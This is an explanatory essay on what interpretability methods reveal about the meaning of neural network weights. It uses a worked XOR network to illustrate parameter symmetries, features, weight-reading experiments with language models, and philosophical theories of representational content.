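# What interpretability methods add to the meaning of a trained neural network's weights

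## What the weights are, and three things "meaning" can refer to

An artificial neural network is a function built from many small units of arithmetic. It takes in a list of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and produces another list, such as a score for each kind of animal the photograph might show. Its weights are numbers that determine how inputs turn into outputs, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions of them. A training procedure, rather than a person, sets these weights. It starts from random values and adjusts them repeatedly until the outputs are close to the desired ones. The resulting file contains only numbers, with no labels or comments.

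Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what computation such a file carries out. Researchers publish claims such as "this unit detects curves" or "this pattern of activity stands for the Golden Gate Bridge", each of which assigns a meaning to part of a network. Whether the part already had that meaning or the researcher supplied it depends on what the weights are and what "meaning" refers to. A network small enough to work through by hand helps clarify both.

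### A network with nine weights

The basic unit of a network, the neuron, multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the results and one more weight called the bias, and passes the sum through a fixed non-linear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's outputs as its inputs. The layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

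Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville (2016), in *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a chapter of their textbook on deep learning, use a network with two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

h2 = ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1)

y = h1 − 2·h2

The network has nine weights, counting biases. Four of them, all equal to 1, connect the inputs to the hidden neurons. The hidden neurons have biases of 0 and −1 and outgoing weights of 1 and −2, and the output has a bias of 0. Each of the two inputs is 0 (off) or 1 (on), so there are four cases to compute.

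| x1 | x2 | h1 | h2 | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The output is 1 when exactly one input is on, a function called exclusive or (XOR). The h1 and h2 columns show activations, which are numbers the network computes for each input. Activations change from one input to the next, while the weights stay the same. In this network, h1 counts the inputs that are on, and h2 is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. The output is h1 minus twice h2, which gives 0 when both inputs are on.

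Computing XOR requires two layers. Minsky and Papert proved in 1969 that a single neuron cannot do it (Jurafsky and Martin, *Speech and Language Processing*, 2024). Goodfellow and colleagues calculate that a purely linear model does best by outputting 0.5 for every input.

The textbook authors chose these nine numbers themselves. Training would have got to a solution by another road. It needs a loss, which is a measure of how wrong the outputs are, and for this task the mean squared error over the four cases will do. Suppose that eight of the weights are already in place but h2's outgoing weight is −1 instead of −2. Three outputs are right. For the input (1, 1) the network gives 1 where it should give 0, so the loss is 1/4, and the slope of the loss with respect to that one weight works out at 0.5. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight a short way against its slope.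 With a step size of 0.5 the weight goes from −1 to −1.25, the faulty output drops from 1 to 0.75, and the procedure starts again. (A real run would move all nine weights at once.)

That procedure doesn't require a neuron that counts, or one that detects when both inputs are on. The training examples specify the output but not what the layers in between should compute, which is why those layers are called "hidden". Goodfellow and colleagues add that the solution gradient descent finds depends on the starting weights, and that it usually wouldn't consist of clean whole numbers like theirs. Their example is therefore much tidier than what researchers find in practice.

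### The same function from other numbers

Swapping the two hidden neurons, so that the one with the bias of −1 comes first and its outgoing weight of −2 moves with it, does not change what the network computes. Multiplying both of h1's incoming weights by 10 and its outgoing weight by 0.1 does not change y either. Over the four cases, h1 then takes the values 0, 10, 10 and 20, and the output receives a tenth of each. This works because ReLU(αz) = α·ReLU(z) for any positive number α. The same can be done with h2 if its bias is multiplied by the same factor as its incoming weights.

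Mathematicians call such a change a parameter symmetry. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* (2024) defines it as any transformation of the weights that leaves the network's output unchanged on every possible input. *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries* (2026) counts one free positive scale factor per neuron and d! possible orderings for a hidden layer of d ReLU neurons. Even for a modest layer of 32 neurons, the orderings alone number about 2.6 × 10³⁵. Deeper networks have the same freedom at every hidden layer. *Geometry-induced Regularization in Deep ReLU Neural Networks* (2024) gives each hidden neuron its own scale factor, and the weight between two neurons changes by the ratio of their factors.

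Some networks have further symmetries. For example, if a neuron's outgoing weights are all zero, its incoming weights can change without affecting the network's output. *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) describes four mechanisms that produce extra symmetries and proves that a substantial set of weight settings has no symmetries beyond reordering and rescaling.

Knowing only that h1's incoming weights equal 1 therefore gives us almost no information about what h1 does, since they could as well be 10 or 0.003. Other quantities stay the same under rescaling. The product of the weights along the path from x1 through h1 to y is 1 at any scale, and the product along the path through h2 is −2. The point at which h2 switches on, where x1 + x2 passes 1, also stays the same because it depends only on the ratio between the bias and the incoming weights. A weight of zero stays at zero. Claims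 about what part of a network does should rest on quantities like these.

The network's output depends on its architecture as well as its weights. If we keep all nine weights but remove the ReLU, each hidden neuron passes on its sum unchanged. The output becomes (x1 + x2) − 2(x1 + x2 − 1), which simplifies to 2 − x1 − x2, the number of inputs that are off.

Nor does knowing the task reveal what the parts do. The following network also gives the right answer in all four cases:

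h1 = ReLU(x1 − x2)

h2 = ReLU(x2 − x1)

y = h1 + h2

In this network, one neuron responds when only x1 is on and the other when only x2 is, so neither counts anything. Reordering or rescaling the neurons cannot turn this network into the earlier one, and their outputs can differ on inputs other than the four XOR cases. Given 0.5 on both inputs, the earlier network outputs 1 and this one outputs 0. Someone who knew only that a network computes XOR could not tell which of the two it was, or whether it was either. A weight has a role only in relation to the architecture and the other weights.

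### Neurons, directions and features

For each input, the original network's two hidden activations are the coordinates of a point in a plane. The four inputs give only three points, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), because the two inputs whose XOR is 1 both land on (1, 0). Researchers call this plane the layer's activation space. In a large model, a layer's activation space has thousands of dimensions, one per neuron.

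A neuron is one axis of that space. A direction is any fixed weighted combination of the axes, and a combination can carry information that no single neuron does. In the example, h1 is the number of inputs that are on, and h2 is 1 when both are on and 0 otherwise. The output neuron computes XOR as h1 − 2·h2. Another combination, h1 − h2, is 1 when at least one input is on and 0 when neither is.

Researchers use the word feature for a property of the input or of the computation that a network is said to represent, often as a direction. The term is hard to define precisely. Olah (2022), in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, considers several definitions. If a feature is any function of the input, then an arbitrary mixture of "car" and "cat" is as good a feature as "car". If a feature has to be a property that people can put into words, the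 definition excludes anything a network has learned that people have no words for. Olah prefers to describe features as the independent units into which a network's representation breaks up, and admits that this is fuzzier.

The XOR network shows why the choice of definition matters. An observer can compute "at least one input is on" from the hidden layer as h1 − h2, but the network never computes it. This value is a feature by the most permissive definition, but not if a feature has to be a working part of the network's own computation.

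Neurons in real networks are often hard to interpret. Some correspond to a recognisable property, and Olah suggests that the non-linear function encourages this because it acts on each neuron separately. Many others are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several seemingly unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving them overlapping directions. Sparse autoencoders are widely used to separate these directions.

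### Role, content and intelligibility

People who ask whether the weights mean anything may have one of three things in mind.

Role is what a part does inside the computation. The role of h2 is to subtract 2 from the output when both inputs are on. Whether h2 has this role doesn't depend on what anyone thinks, and it can be tested by deleting h2. The output for (1, 1) then goes from 0 to 2, while the other three outputs don't change.

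Content is what a part is about. If x1 and x2 are connected to the two switches of a staircase lamp, y indicates whether the lamp is lit. If they are instead the pass-or-fail verdicts of two examiners, y indicates whether the examiners disagree about a candidate. The nine weights and the role of every part are the same in both cases, so the content must depend on something beyond the numbers, perhaps where the inputs come from, what the network's training rewarded, or what happens to its output. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) frames the problem as explaining what makes a representation stand for cats and not for dogs or cat-shaped things. Philosophers have rival theories about this, and *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) favours one that stresses the downstream parts that use a representation.

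Intelligibility is how well a reader can follow what is going on, and it depends on the reader and on the notation. Here is the XOR network again:

y = 0.4·ReLU(2.5·x1 + 2.5·x2) − 6.25·ReLU(0.32·x1 + 0.32·x2 − 0.32)

This is the same function as before, with the same two neurons doing the same two jobs, but hardly anyone would recognise it at a glance. Some definitions of interpretability refer to human understanding. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines interpreting an AI system as explaining what it is doing "in human-understandable terms". It then distinguishes a narrower project, representational interpretability, which tries to explain the system's internal representations and so is mostly concerned with content.

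An experiment from November 2026 separates role from content in a trained network. In *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, Ahmed (2026) trained small image classifiers of about 125,000 weights and gave every weight, as plain text, to Claude Opus 5.5, a large language model from Anthropic. The model could not run the networks and received no class names. One classifier had learned CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the standard order, the four vehicle classes are outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9, and the six animal classes are the other outputs. In seven of the classifier's hidden neurons, the signs of the outgoing weights split the outputs into these same two groups. Ahmed then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7, while the classifier's accuracy stayed at 82%, and asked the model again.

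Opus 5.5 found the new grouping correctly, but every class pair it then interpreted was wrong because it named the outputs as if they were still in the standard order. For instance, it called output 2 "bird" when it was really "airplane". The weights showed which outputs belong together, which is a fact about their roles, but the names came from Opus 5.5's memory of a famous dataset. This was a single run with a single model, and it does not show that the classifier's outputs lacked content, since anyone could have identified the airplane output by running the classifier on photographs of aircraft. It does show that a description can get the structure right, read well and still be wrong about the subject matter. In the unaltered network, the same guesswork would have produced the right names, and nobody would have noticed that they were guesses.

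Most disputes over interpretability methods are easier to follow once it is clear which sense of "meaning" is involved. Whether weights mean anything before anyone looks at them is mainly a question about content. The XOR network suggests that they already have roles, since h2 did its subtracting before anyone described it, and intelligibility hardly applies without a reader. How to divide a network into parts, and what can be learned from the weights that join them, are questions about role. Describing a network in words involves both content and intelligibility, and it is the step most easily influenced by the describer's own expectations. Experiments that change a network and observe the output test claims about role, but they are evidence about content only when combined with a theory of what content is. Controls on random or untrained networks test whether an apparent role or content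 belongs to the network or to the method. Searching for rival interpretations tests whether the evidence supports only one assignment of roles. Comparison with a known answer, where one exists, is the most direct check on role. A practical result can show that an interpretation is useful, but not that it is the only one that would have been useful.

### A compiled program with no source code

People most often explain what interpretability researchers do by comparing it to reverse engineering software. Programmers write source code, which has variable names and comments, and a compiler turns it into a binary, a long string of machine instructions that looks like noise to almost everyone. Reverse engineers can often work out what a binary does even without the source. Olah compares the weights to the binary, the architecture to the machine that runs it, activations to the contents of memory,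 and a neuron or direction to a variable.

The comparison correctly shows that structure can be present but unread. A compiled program also looks like a wall of numbers without visible meaning, as the essay *Reading Made-Up Minds* points out, yet nobody concludes that the program does nothing intelligible. The comparison also correctly places the difficulty in interpretation, since researchers can already inspect every weight and activation. *Visualizing Weights* (Voss, Cammarata and colleagues, 2021) says the hard part is working out what the values represent. A reader learns very little from a line of code such as y = x + 5 without knowing what x and y are, and the same is true of a weight of 5 between two unknown neurons. Olah (2023), in the recorded talk *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, gives an example from an image classifier. A small grid of weights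 between two neurons is hard to interpret on its own. Once other evidence suggests that the first neuron responds to dog heads and the second to a dog's head and neck together, the grid makes sense, because the positive weights lie on the side where the head should be. Olah cautions that labels like "dog head" work as variable names, which help researchers keep track of a neuron but don't prove what it does.

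The comparison fails because ordinary software starts as source code, whereas training turns an objective directly into a network's weights and, in Olah's words, "there was never anything like source code in the middle". A decompiler may have to invent variable names, but the programmer's own names were in a source file, now lost, that would show whether the invented ones are close. An interpretation of a trained network has no such original, so it is a new text that researchers can compare only with the network.

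The contrast became sharper in November 2026, when networks appeared that do have something like a source. Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, reported that GPT-6 Astra, a large language model from OpenAI, could write the weights of small game-playing networks directly, without training them. (*Reading Made-Up Minds* had claimed that nobody could write weights by hand and that nothing suggested anyone ever would.) Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, replicated the result. They then gave Astra's network for the arcade game Breakout, along with the game's rules, to two language models, Opus 5.5 and Astra itself, and asked each to translate the weights into a Python program without running the network. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. According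 to both translations, two neurons track which way the ball is moving, four predict the column where it will come down, and the next layer steers the paddle there. The researchers could compare these roles with the design Astra had described when it wrote the weights, and they matched.

The written network looks unlike a trained one. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights (about 4%) differ from zero, and their median size is 10. A network trained on the same kind of task by reinforcement learning (trial, error and reward) uses nearly all of its weights, and their median size is 0.08. The difference in size is weak evidence on its own, because ReLU networks can be rescaled so freely. The zeros are better evidence, because no reordering or rescaling creates or removes them. *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (2026) found the same pattern in 21 transformers (the type of network behind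 language models) with written weights, where 99% of the weights were exactly zero and 95% of the rest were small whole numbers or powers of two. The paper calls such networks "programs in network form".

Successfully decompiling networks of this kind is therefore weak evidence that trained ones will decompile as neatly. Goworek and colleagues also asked Astra to write a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task for which nobody has a short list of rules. Its attempts averaged 49.6% accuracy. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit scored 82%, and a network of the same architecture trained on examples reached 96.7%. The trained network does something that Astra could not write down as a plan, and nobody else had written a plan for it either.

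## Whether weights have content before anyone interprets them

The nine weights of the XOR network don't determine whether y is about a staircase lamp or a disagreement between examiners. A theory of content is an account of what does determine this. Philosophers developed the main theories between the 1970s and the 1990s, mostly for human and animal minds, and they disagree about how much an interpreter contributes. An interpreter discovers a content if the facts had already fixed it, selects one if the facts allow several, and creates one if there was none before.

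Researchers often use the word "feature" to mean either a content, such as the position of the switches, or its vehicle, the part of the network that carries that content, such as the activation of h2. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* recommends keeping the two meanings separate. Researchers can find a vehicle without knowing what content it carries.

### Information and history

The simplest theory equates content with information. If the four input cases are equally common, h2 carries 0.81 bits of information about whether both switches are up, which is all the information there is on that question. For comparison, the result of a fair coin toss carries one bit. *Use and usability* (2026) describes this as the least restrictive concept of representation, under which an internal state represents anything it statistically depends on, whether or not the system uses that dependence.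 By that standard, a person's heart rate represents their excitement. A network with random weights also has representations, because its activations vary with its inputs.

Someone who applies this standard finds something real, but far too much of it. The same h2 carries 0.31 bits about the first switch alone, 0.31 bits about whether the lamp is lit, and some information about the people who last used the stairs. Calling "both switches are up" *the* content of h2 means selecting one item from a long list.

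Fred Dretske (1981), in *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, set a stricter standard. A signal carries the information that something is F only if the signal, together with what the receiver already knows, makes it certain that the thing is F. Such a signal can never occur without F, so this standard alone doesn't explain how a representation can be wrong. Dretske proposed a learning period in which training ties an internal state to F. Afterwards the state keeps that content even when something else triggers it, and those later cases count as errors. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) calls this the most sustained attempt to get from information to representation, but finds its weakness in the learning period. Jerry Fodor had argued in the 1980s that if some G would have triggered the state during learning, had one appeared, then the state was tied to "F or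 G" all along and its later responses to G are not errors.

Unlike most animals, neural networks have a learning period with a definite start and finish, but Fodor's objection still applies to them. If every photograph of a wolf in a training set includes snow, the training set doesn't determine whether a neuron that separates wolves from dogs represents wolves or snow.

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander replaced perfect correlation with function. On their theories, a state represents what natural selection gave it the function of representing. The standard example is the signal in a frog's visual system that makes the frog snap its tongue at small, dark, moving things, which are usually flies. Millikan (1984), in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, looks at the mechanisms that use the signal. Snapping helped the frog's ancestors only when the thing was food, so she concludes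 that the signal means food. Neander looks at what the visual system evolved to respond to, and concludes that the signal means something small, dark and moving. Both hold that the signal meant something before any biologist studied it.

In *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), Nicholas Shea extends this approach from evolution to learning, which makes it easier to apply to networks. As Harding summarises the theory in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, a component represents a property when it carries correlational information about that property and this information helps explain how the system performs its task. A task here is a robust behaviour that selection or learning has stabilised. Tasks are easier to state for networks than for animals, since training optimises an explicit objective. But language models are trained in several stages with different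 objectives, and Harding thinks it is unclear whether learning from examples inside a prompt counts as stabilising anything.

Historical theories have the odd consequence that identical weights can differ in content. Suppose gradient descent found one copy of the nine weights while training on records from a staircase, the textbook authors wrote an identical copy by hand, and a random number generator produced a third by luck. On Millikan's theory, the trained copy can be about switches, while the lucky copy is about nothing. Donald Davidson's "Swampman" (1987), an exact replica of a person that lightning happens to assemble in a swamp, raises the same difficulty for human beliefs. Those who accept the consequence can say that interpreters discover content, but the weights alone don't hold enough evidence for it, and some of the rest lies in the training records.

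### Use, best interpretation, and the user's say-so

Ned Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, held that a state's content depends on its role in thought: what causes it, how it combines with other states, and what it leads to. For example, a word means "and" if people infer both A and B from "A and B", and infer "A and B" from the two separate claims. A network's weights determine how its internal states interact, so on this theory a researcher who has only the weights file may be able to learn more about content.

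However, internal role doesn't determine reference. In a 1975 thought experiment by Hilary Putnam, a distant planet has a liquid that looks and behaves like water but has a different chemical make-up. A person there whose mental states work exactly like those of someone on Earth still thinks about the other liquid when thinking "water". Block therefore added a second factor that links internal role to the world. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, treats the point as an objection to interpreting AI systems and suggests ways around it. Interpreters can include the environment in their evidence. They can also limit themselves to "narrow" content, which depends only on internal states, or write "the clear liquid around here" instead of "water".

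Chalmers groups most theories of content under two principles, information and use. The information principle bases a state's content on what normally causes the state, and the use principle bases it on the state's effects. The information principle works well for perception but badly for ideas such as addition or democracy, which have no typical look. The use principle works better for abstract ideas but often leaves several interpretations open. Many philosophers therefore combine the two.

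Interpretability methods divide the same way. A researcher who trains a probe (a small classifier that reads a property off a network's activations) and concludes that a layer represents cats is assuming that content comes from the information a layer carries. If the researcher instead amplifies a direction and finds that the model starts producing text about cats, the same conclusion assumes that content comes from use. Neither experiment establishes content without the corresponding principle, and researchers seldom state which one they accept.

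A different tradition starts from the interpreter. Davidson (1973) and David Lewis (1974) both wrote papers called *Radical Interpretation*. Lewis imagines that we know all the physical facts about a man named Karl and nothing else, and must work out his beliefs, desires and meanings from them. Davidson lets the interpreter use only behaviour as evidence. Both require some charity, so that the person being interpreted comes out as broadly rational and mostly right about his surroundings. Chalmers (2025) describes a version for AI, in which the known facts are a network's structure, weights, activations, history and environment.

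Daniel Dennett (1987), in *The Intentional Stance*, held that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them reliably predicts what it does. People can predict a chess computer's move by assuming that it wants to win and knows the rules, without knowing anything about its circuits. Which attribution predicts best is a fact whether or not anyone makes the attribution, so the interpreter does not create the content. The chess computer's moves would form the same pattern even if nobody observed them. When two attributions predict equally well, Dennett and Davidson accepted that there may be no further fact to decide between them, so the interpreter chooses.

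John Searle held that a program's symbols, like ink on a page, have only the meaning that people give them. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), he describes a person in a room who answers questions written in Chinese by following rules for manipulating the characters. The answers are good, but the person doesn't understand them. Searle concluded that running a program isn't enough for understanding.

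This is plausible for the hand-written XOR network, where an electrician decides what to connect, but less so for a trained network. Ink gets its meaning from a writer who meant something by it, but nobody meant anything by the hidden neurons that gradient descent produced. On Searle's view, those neurons have no content until someone interprets them, while on Shea's view, training can give them a function that nobody had in mind.

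### A stone that computes XOR

Even if Searle is right about content, roles such as h2's subtraction might not depend on an interpreter. Two well-known arguments challenge this, because if they are sound, any object can count as running any program.

Putnam (1988) gave one in the appendix to *Representation and Reality*. It concerns finite automata, which are abstract machines with a limited number of states and rules for moving between them. The steps are easiest to follow with a stone and the XOR network's run on the input (1, 1).

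1. List the states of the computation in order. The network starts with the inputs (1, 1), moves to the hidden activations (2, 1) and ends with the output 0.
2. Watch a stone for three minutes. Its surroundings keep affecting it, through light, heat and gravity, so it is never in exactly the same physical state twice. Call its states in the three minutes s1, s2 and s3.
3. Write a translation in which s1 counts as the inputs, s2 as the hidden activations and s3 as the output. If a computation returns to an earlier state, let that state stand for "s1 or s3", or whatever combination the order requires.
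4. The laws of physics take the stone from s1 to s2 and from s2 to s3. Under the translation, the stone has gone through every state of the computation, and each state caused the next.
5. Nothing in these steps depended on the choice of stone or the choice of program. Every ordinary object therefore implements every automaton of this kind.

A stone doesn't respond to inputs, so Putnam draws a narrower conclusion about automata that take inputs and give outputs. He argues that anything with the right input-output behaviour implements every automaton with that behaviour. This result is more worrying for interpretability. The two XOR networks, the one that counts and the one that compares, give the same outputs in all four cases. If Putnam were right, each would implement the other, and a researcher would have nothing to find out by looking inside.

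Searle (1992) argued in *The Rediscovery of the Mind* that whether something computes depends on how an observer describes it, so physics could not discover it. He reasoned that computation operates on symbols such as 0 and 1, which people assign to voltages or molecules that are not 0s or 1s by nature. He also argued that, for any program, a large enough object contains some pattern of events with the program's structure. In his example, the wall behind his desk was running WordStar, a word processor of the time.

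Chalmers replied in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996) that a program's rules are conditional, so an implementation must also get right what would have happened in cases that didn't occur. Given (0, 1), the XOR network would have output 1. The stone's translation has no entry for (0, 1), and no law guarantees that a stone in some other initial state would have ended up in a state that counts as 1. If a passing lorry had shaken the stone in the first minute, the stone might have entered a state that the translation doesn't cover.

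Chalmers then found that this isn't quite enough, because an object with a reliable clock and a dial that stays where someone sets it can satisfy all the conditionals of a simple automaton without inputs, given a clever enough translation. Chalmers blamed this on treating each state of the machine as a single unit without parts. The states of real computations have components, so each component must correspond to its own part of the object, and the parts must affect one another as the rules specify. To implement the XOR network, an object needs separate parts for x1, x2, h1, h2 and y, and switching the h2 part from 1 to 0 has to raise y by 2. Unlike a stone, a computer running the file has such a part.

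That answer protects roles from the original arguments, but it depends on which translations are allowed. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) describe a recent theorem showing that unrestricted translations would let almost any suitable network implement any algorithm. They still accept the permissive definition of implementation, but they consider a translation useful as an explanation only when it helps predict what the system will do with new inputs, which contrived translations usually don't.

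### An AND gate that is also an OR gate

Searle conceded that a stricter definition of computation might rule out the claim that a wall runs a word processor. He thought the deeper point was that people assign the 0s and 1s. A simple electrical gate shows how much of that point still holds after Chalmers's reply. The gate has two input wires and one output wire, each at a high or low voltage.

| Input A | Input B | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
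|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

Suppose a logic gate outputs high voltage when both inputs are high, and low voltage otherwise. If high voltage stands for 1, this is an AND gate, because the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1. If high voltage stands for 0, it is an OR gate, because the output is 1 when at least one input is 1. Neither reading is contrived, since each gives every part of the gate its own role and correctly predicts the output even for inputs the gate has not received. No experiment on the gate can show that one reading is correct, because both predict the same voltages.

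The XOR network can also be read in two ways. On the four standard inputs, h2 acts as an AND gate, but if we swap 0 and 1 throughout, it becomes an OR gate. The same swap changes h1 − h2 from a test of whether at least one input is on to a test of whether both are on. XOR becomes its opposite, a test of whether the two inputs are equal.

The numbers in a network aren't mere labels, as the names of voltages are, since multiplying a weight by 0 adds nothing to the next layer and multiplying it by 1 adds the whole weight. The swap therefore leaves roles alone, and h2 still subtracts 2 from the output in the same physical situation. But it does change whether that situation counts as "both true" or "both false". The numbers don't determine which, because an electrician could have wired "up" to 0 as easily as to 1.

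Oron Shagrir (2001) and Mark Sprevak (2010) argued that a system's content helps determine what it computes, so the wires would have to represent something before the gate could be definitely AND. Joe Dewhurst (2018) replied that the gate performs a single physical computation, which can be labelled either AND or OR. On either view, somebody or something has to supply the reading. Geiger and colleagues, for instance, assume that a system's inputs and outputs already have content when they work out what its internal states represent. The assumption is fairly safe for a classifier whose outputs are "cat" and "dog", because its makers attached those words to the outputs, but this means that the makers supplied part of the meaning.

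### Whether a fact has a place in the weights

The vehicles of content discussed so far have been activations, which are temporary. But a language model also seems to know that Paris is the capital of France when nobody is asking. Chalmers (2025) calls such attitudes dispositional and locates them in the weights, while he locates occurrent attitudes, such as an active judgment, in the activations. An older dispute is about whether one stored fact corresponds to one identifiable thing in the weights.

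William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon argued in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology* (1990) that certain connectionist networks don't contain beliefs as common sense understands them. Suppose Alice has two good reasons to go to the office. She could send e-mail from there, and she could talk to her research assistant. Common sense allows that she had both reasons but went because of only one. For that to be possible, beliefs must be separate states, each able to cause an action without the others.

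Ramsey and colleagues trained a network with 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit to mark 16 sentences, such as "dogs have fur", as true or false, and it learned them all. Every weight contributed to many of the answers, so they saw no sense in asking whether the stored fact about dogs, rather than another fact, had produced a particular output. They then trained a second network on the same sentences plus one more, and its weights differed throughout. They could find nothing common to the two networks' units and weights that would count as believing that dogs have fur. They concluded that if human memory works like this, people don't have beliefs as common sense understands them.

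Andy Clark replied that Ramsey, Stich and Garon had analyzed networks at too low a level. Statistical grouping of a network's hidden activations often brings related inputs together, and two networks with very different weights can produce similar groupings. Paul Smolensky (1995) argued that networks that accept a given sentence do share a property defined over the weights as a whole. Malcolm Forster and Eric Saidel (1994) disputed the claim that no particular stored representation can be singled out as the cause of an output. They constructed a network in which one representation was causally active while another, stored in the same units and connections, was not.

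The two XOR networks are a small example of this, if each of the four cases counts as a stored fact. In the counting network, deleting h2 spoils only the answer for (1, 1), whereas deleting h1 spoils three answers. In the comparing network, deleting h1 spoils only (1, 0) and deleting h2 spoils only (0, 1). The two networks therefore differ in how separately they store the same four facts. Ramsey and colleagues found a property of their own network, and researchers have to check for it in each new one.

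Evidence from language models is mixed. Researchers edited the part of a model that seemed to store the Eiffel Tower's location so that the model placed the tower in Rome. The model then also advised travellers to fly to Rome to see it, which is roughly what we would expect if the fact were stored in one place. But as Chalmers points out, the edit works in only one direction. Given "Rome has a tower called", the edited model doesn't continue with "the Eiffel Tower", as a person who believed the new fact would. This suggests that the edited weights help the model answer one type of question about the tower but don't amount to a belief about where it is.

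### How text could be about the world

Because a language model's inputs are pieces of text, one can doubt whether any of its states are about towers. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, Stevan Harnad (1990) asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a first language from only a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each entry leads to more entries, so the learner never reaches anything that isn't a symbol. As a remedy, Harnad proposed connecting a system's basic symbols to the world through the senses, with neural networks learning to sort sensory input into categories.

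Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière (2023) revived the question for language models in *The Vector Grounding Problem*. They distinguish several senses of grounding and concentrate on reference, which is what makes an internal state about something in the world. Their answer resembles Shea's theory. Text carries information about the world because people wrote it in response to the world. A model's internal states can inherit that information, and they refer to things if training selected them because they carry it. Predicting the next word doesn't obviously involve the world, but fine-tuning on human preferences can reward answers for being true. On this account, sensors and a body are neither necessary nor sufficient for reference, since a camera only provides another stream of numbers.

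Other proposals explain the link between models and the world differently. Harding reports that Ellie Pavlick combines internal role with a causal theory of reference, and that Matthew Mandelkern and Tal Linzen hold that models refer by belonging to a community of language users, much as a person can refer to Aristotle without having met him. Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, doubts that models represent the world directly and holds that they represent a class of appropriate text constructed by the models' makers.

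This affects the labels interpretability researchers write. Suppose a direction in a model becomes active whenever the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge. The labels "the Golden Gate Bridge" and "text of the sort people write about the Golden Gate Bridge" fit that activity equally well. The first label is correct if Mollo and Millière are right, and the second is correct if Ruyant is right. Researchers can't find out which is correct by recording the direction's activity on more text.

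### Harding's three conditions

Researchers can't wait for philosophers to agree before testing claims about representation. Harding's solution was to take conditions that rival theories have in common and turn them into experiments. A pattern of activations represents a property, for a system performing some task, if it meets three conditions:

- *Information*: the pattern carries information about the property.
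- *Use*: the system uses that information to perform the task.
- *Misrepresentation*: the pattern could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding presents these as building blocks and doesn't claim that they form a definition. The test for information is a probe. If Z is the property and h the activations, the information that h carries about Z is I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), where H(Z) is the uncertainty about Z beforehand and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains once h is known. A probe's average error, measured as cross-entropy, can't be lower than H(Z | h), so a small enough error on new examples guarantees that h carries at least a certain amount of information about Z.

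Testing whether the system uses the information is harder. The basic method is to remove the information and see whether the system performs worse. But nobody knows how the rest of the network extracts the information, so Harding requires the change to make every plausible successful probe less certain. Plausible probes are, for example, linear and no larger than necessary. The change must also leave everything else unchanged, which is difficult because activations usually carry several kinds of information together. Harding's example is a model that fills in the missing verb in "The man with the children [blank] at us". If researchers remove the information about which nouns are plural but accidentally damage the information about grammatical structure too, they can learn little from a wrong verb.

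The XOR network shows how serious the second difficulty can be. Its hidden layer carries full information about whether at least one input is on, although the network never computes that quantity. Nobody can remove all of this information and keep the answers correct, because a correct answer of 1 reveals that an input is on. Someone using a crude test would therefore conclude that the network uses "at least one input is on". The test fails because it requires everything else to stay unchanged, which is impossible in any experiment on this network.

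Suppose the switches are at (0, 1) and someone forces h2 to 1. The output y falls from 1 to −1, and a lamp that lights when y is above 0.5 goes out, as it should if both switches were up. We can say that h2 misrepresented the switches only because the network has a task that makes the dark lamp a mistake; without a task, h2 would just have a different value.

The source of that standard is disputed. The forum post *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)* objects that a system with genuine content should be able to be wrong "by its own lights", without an outside judge, and that measures of shared information cannot account for being wrong. A language model that continues a false text with another falsehood has predicted the text well, so it made no error by the standard of prediction. Harding deliberately avoids the problem by stipulating the task. *Representation in large language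 models* (2025) objects that tying every claim to one task makes the claims less general. It also drops the misrepresentation condition, on the ground that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves.

Geiger and colleagues show that what counts as an error can depend on the interpreter. Their example is a task with two pairs of items, such as two shapes and two faces. The answer is yes if both pairs match or neither does. A simple algorithm uses one variable for whether the shapes match and another for whether the faces match, then compares the two. Suppose a network follows this algorithm, except that one pair of different faces puts it into the state it normally enters for matching faces. It then gives the wrong answer, and we might want to say that it misrepresented the faces.

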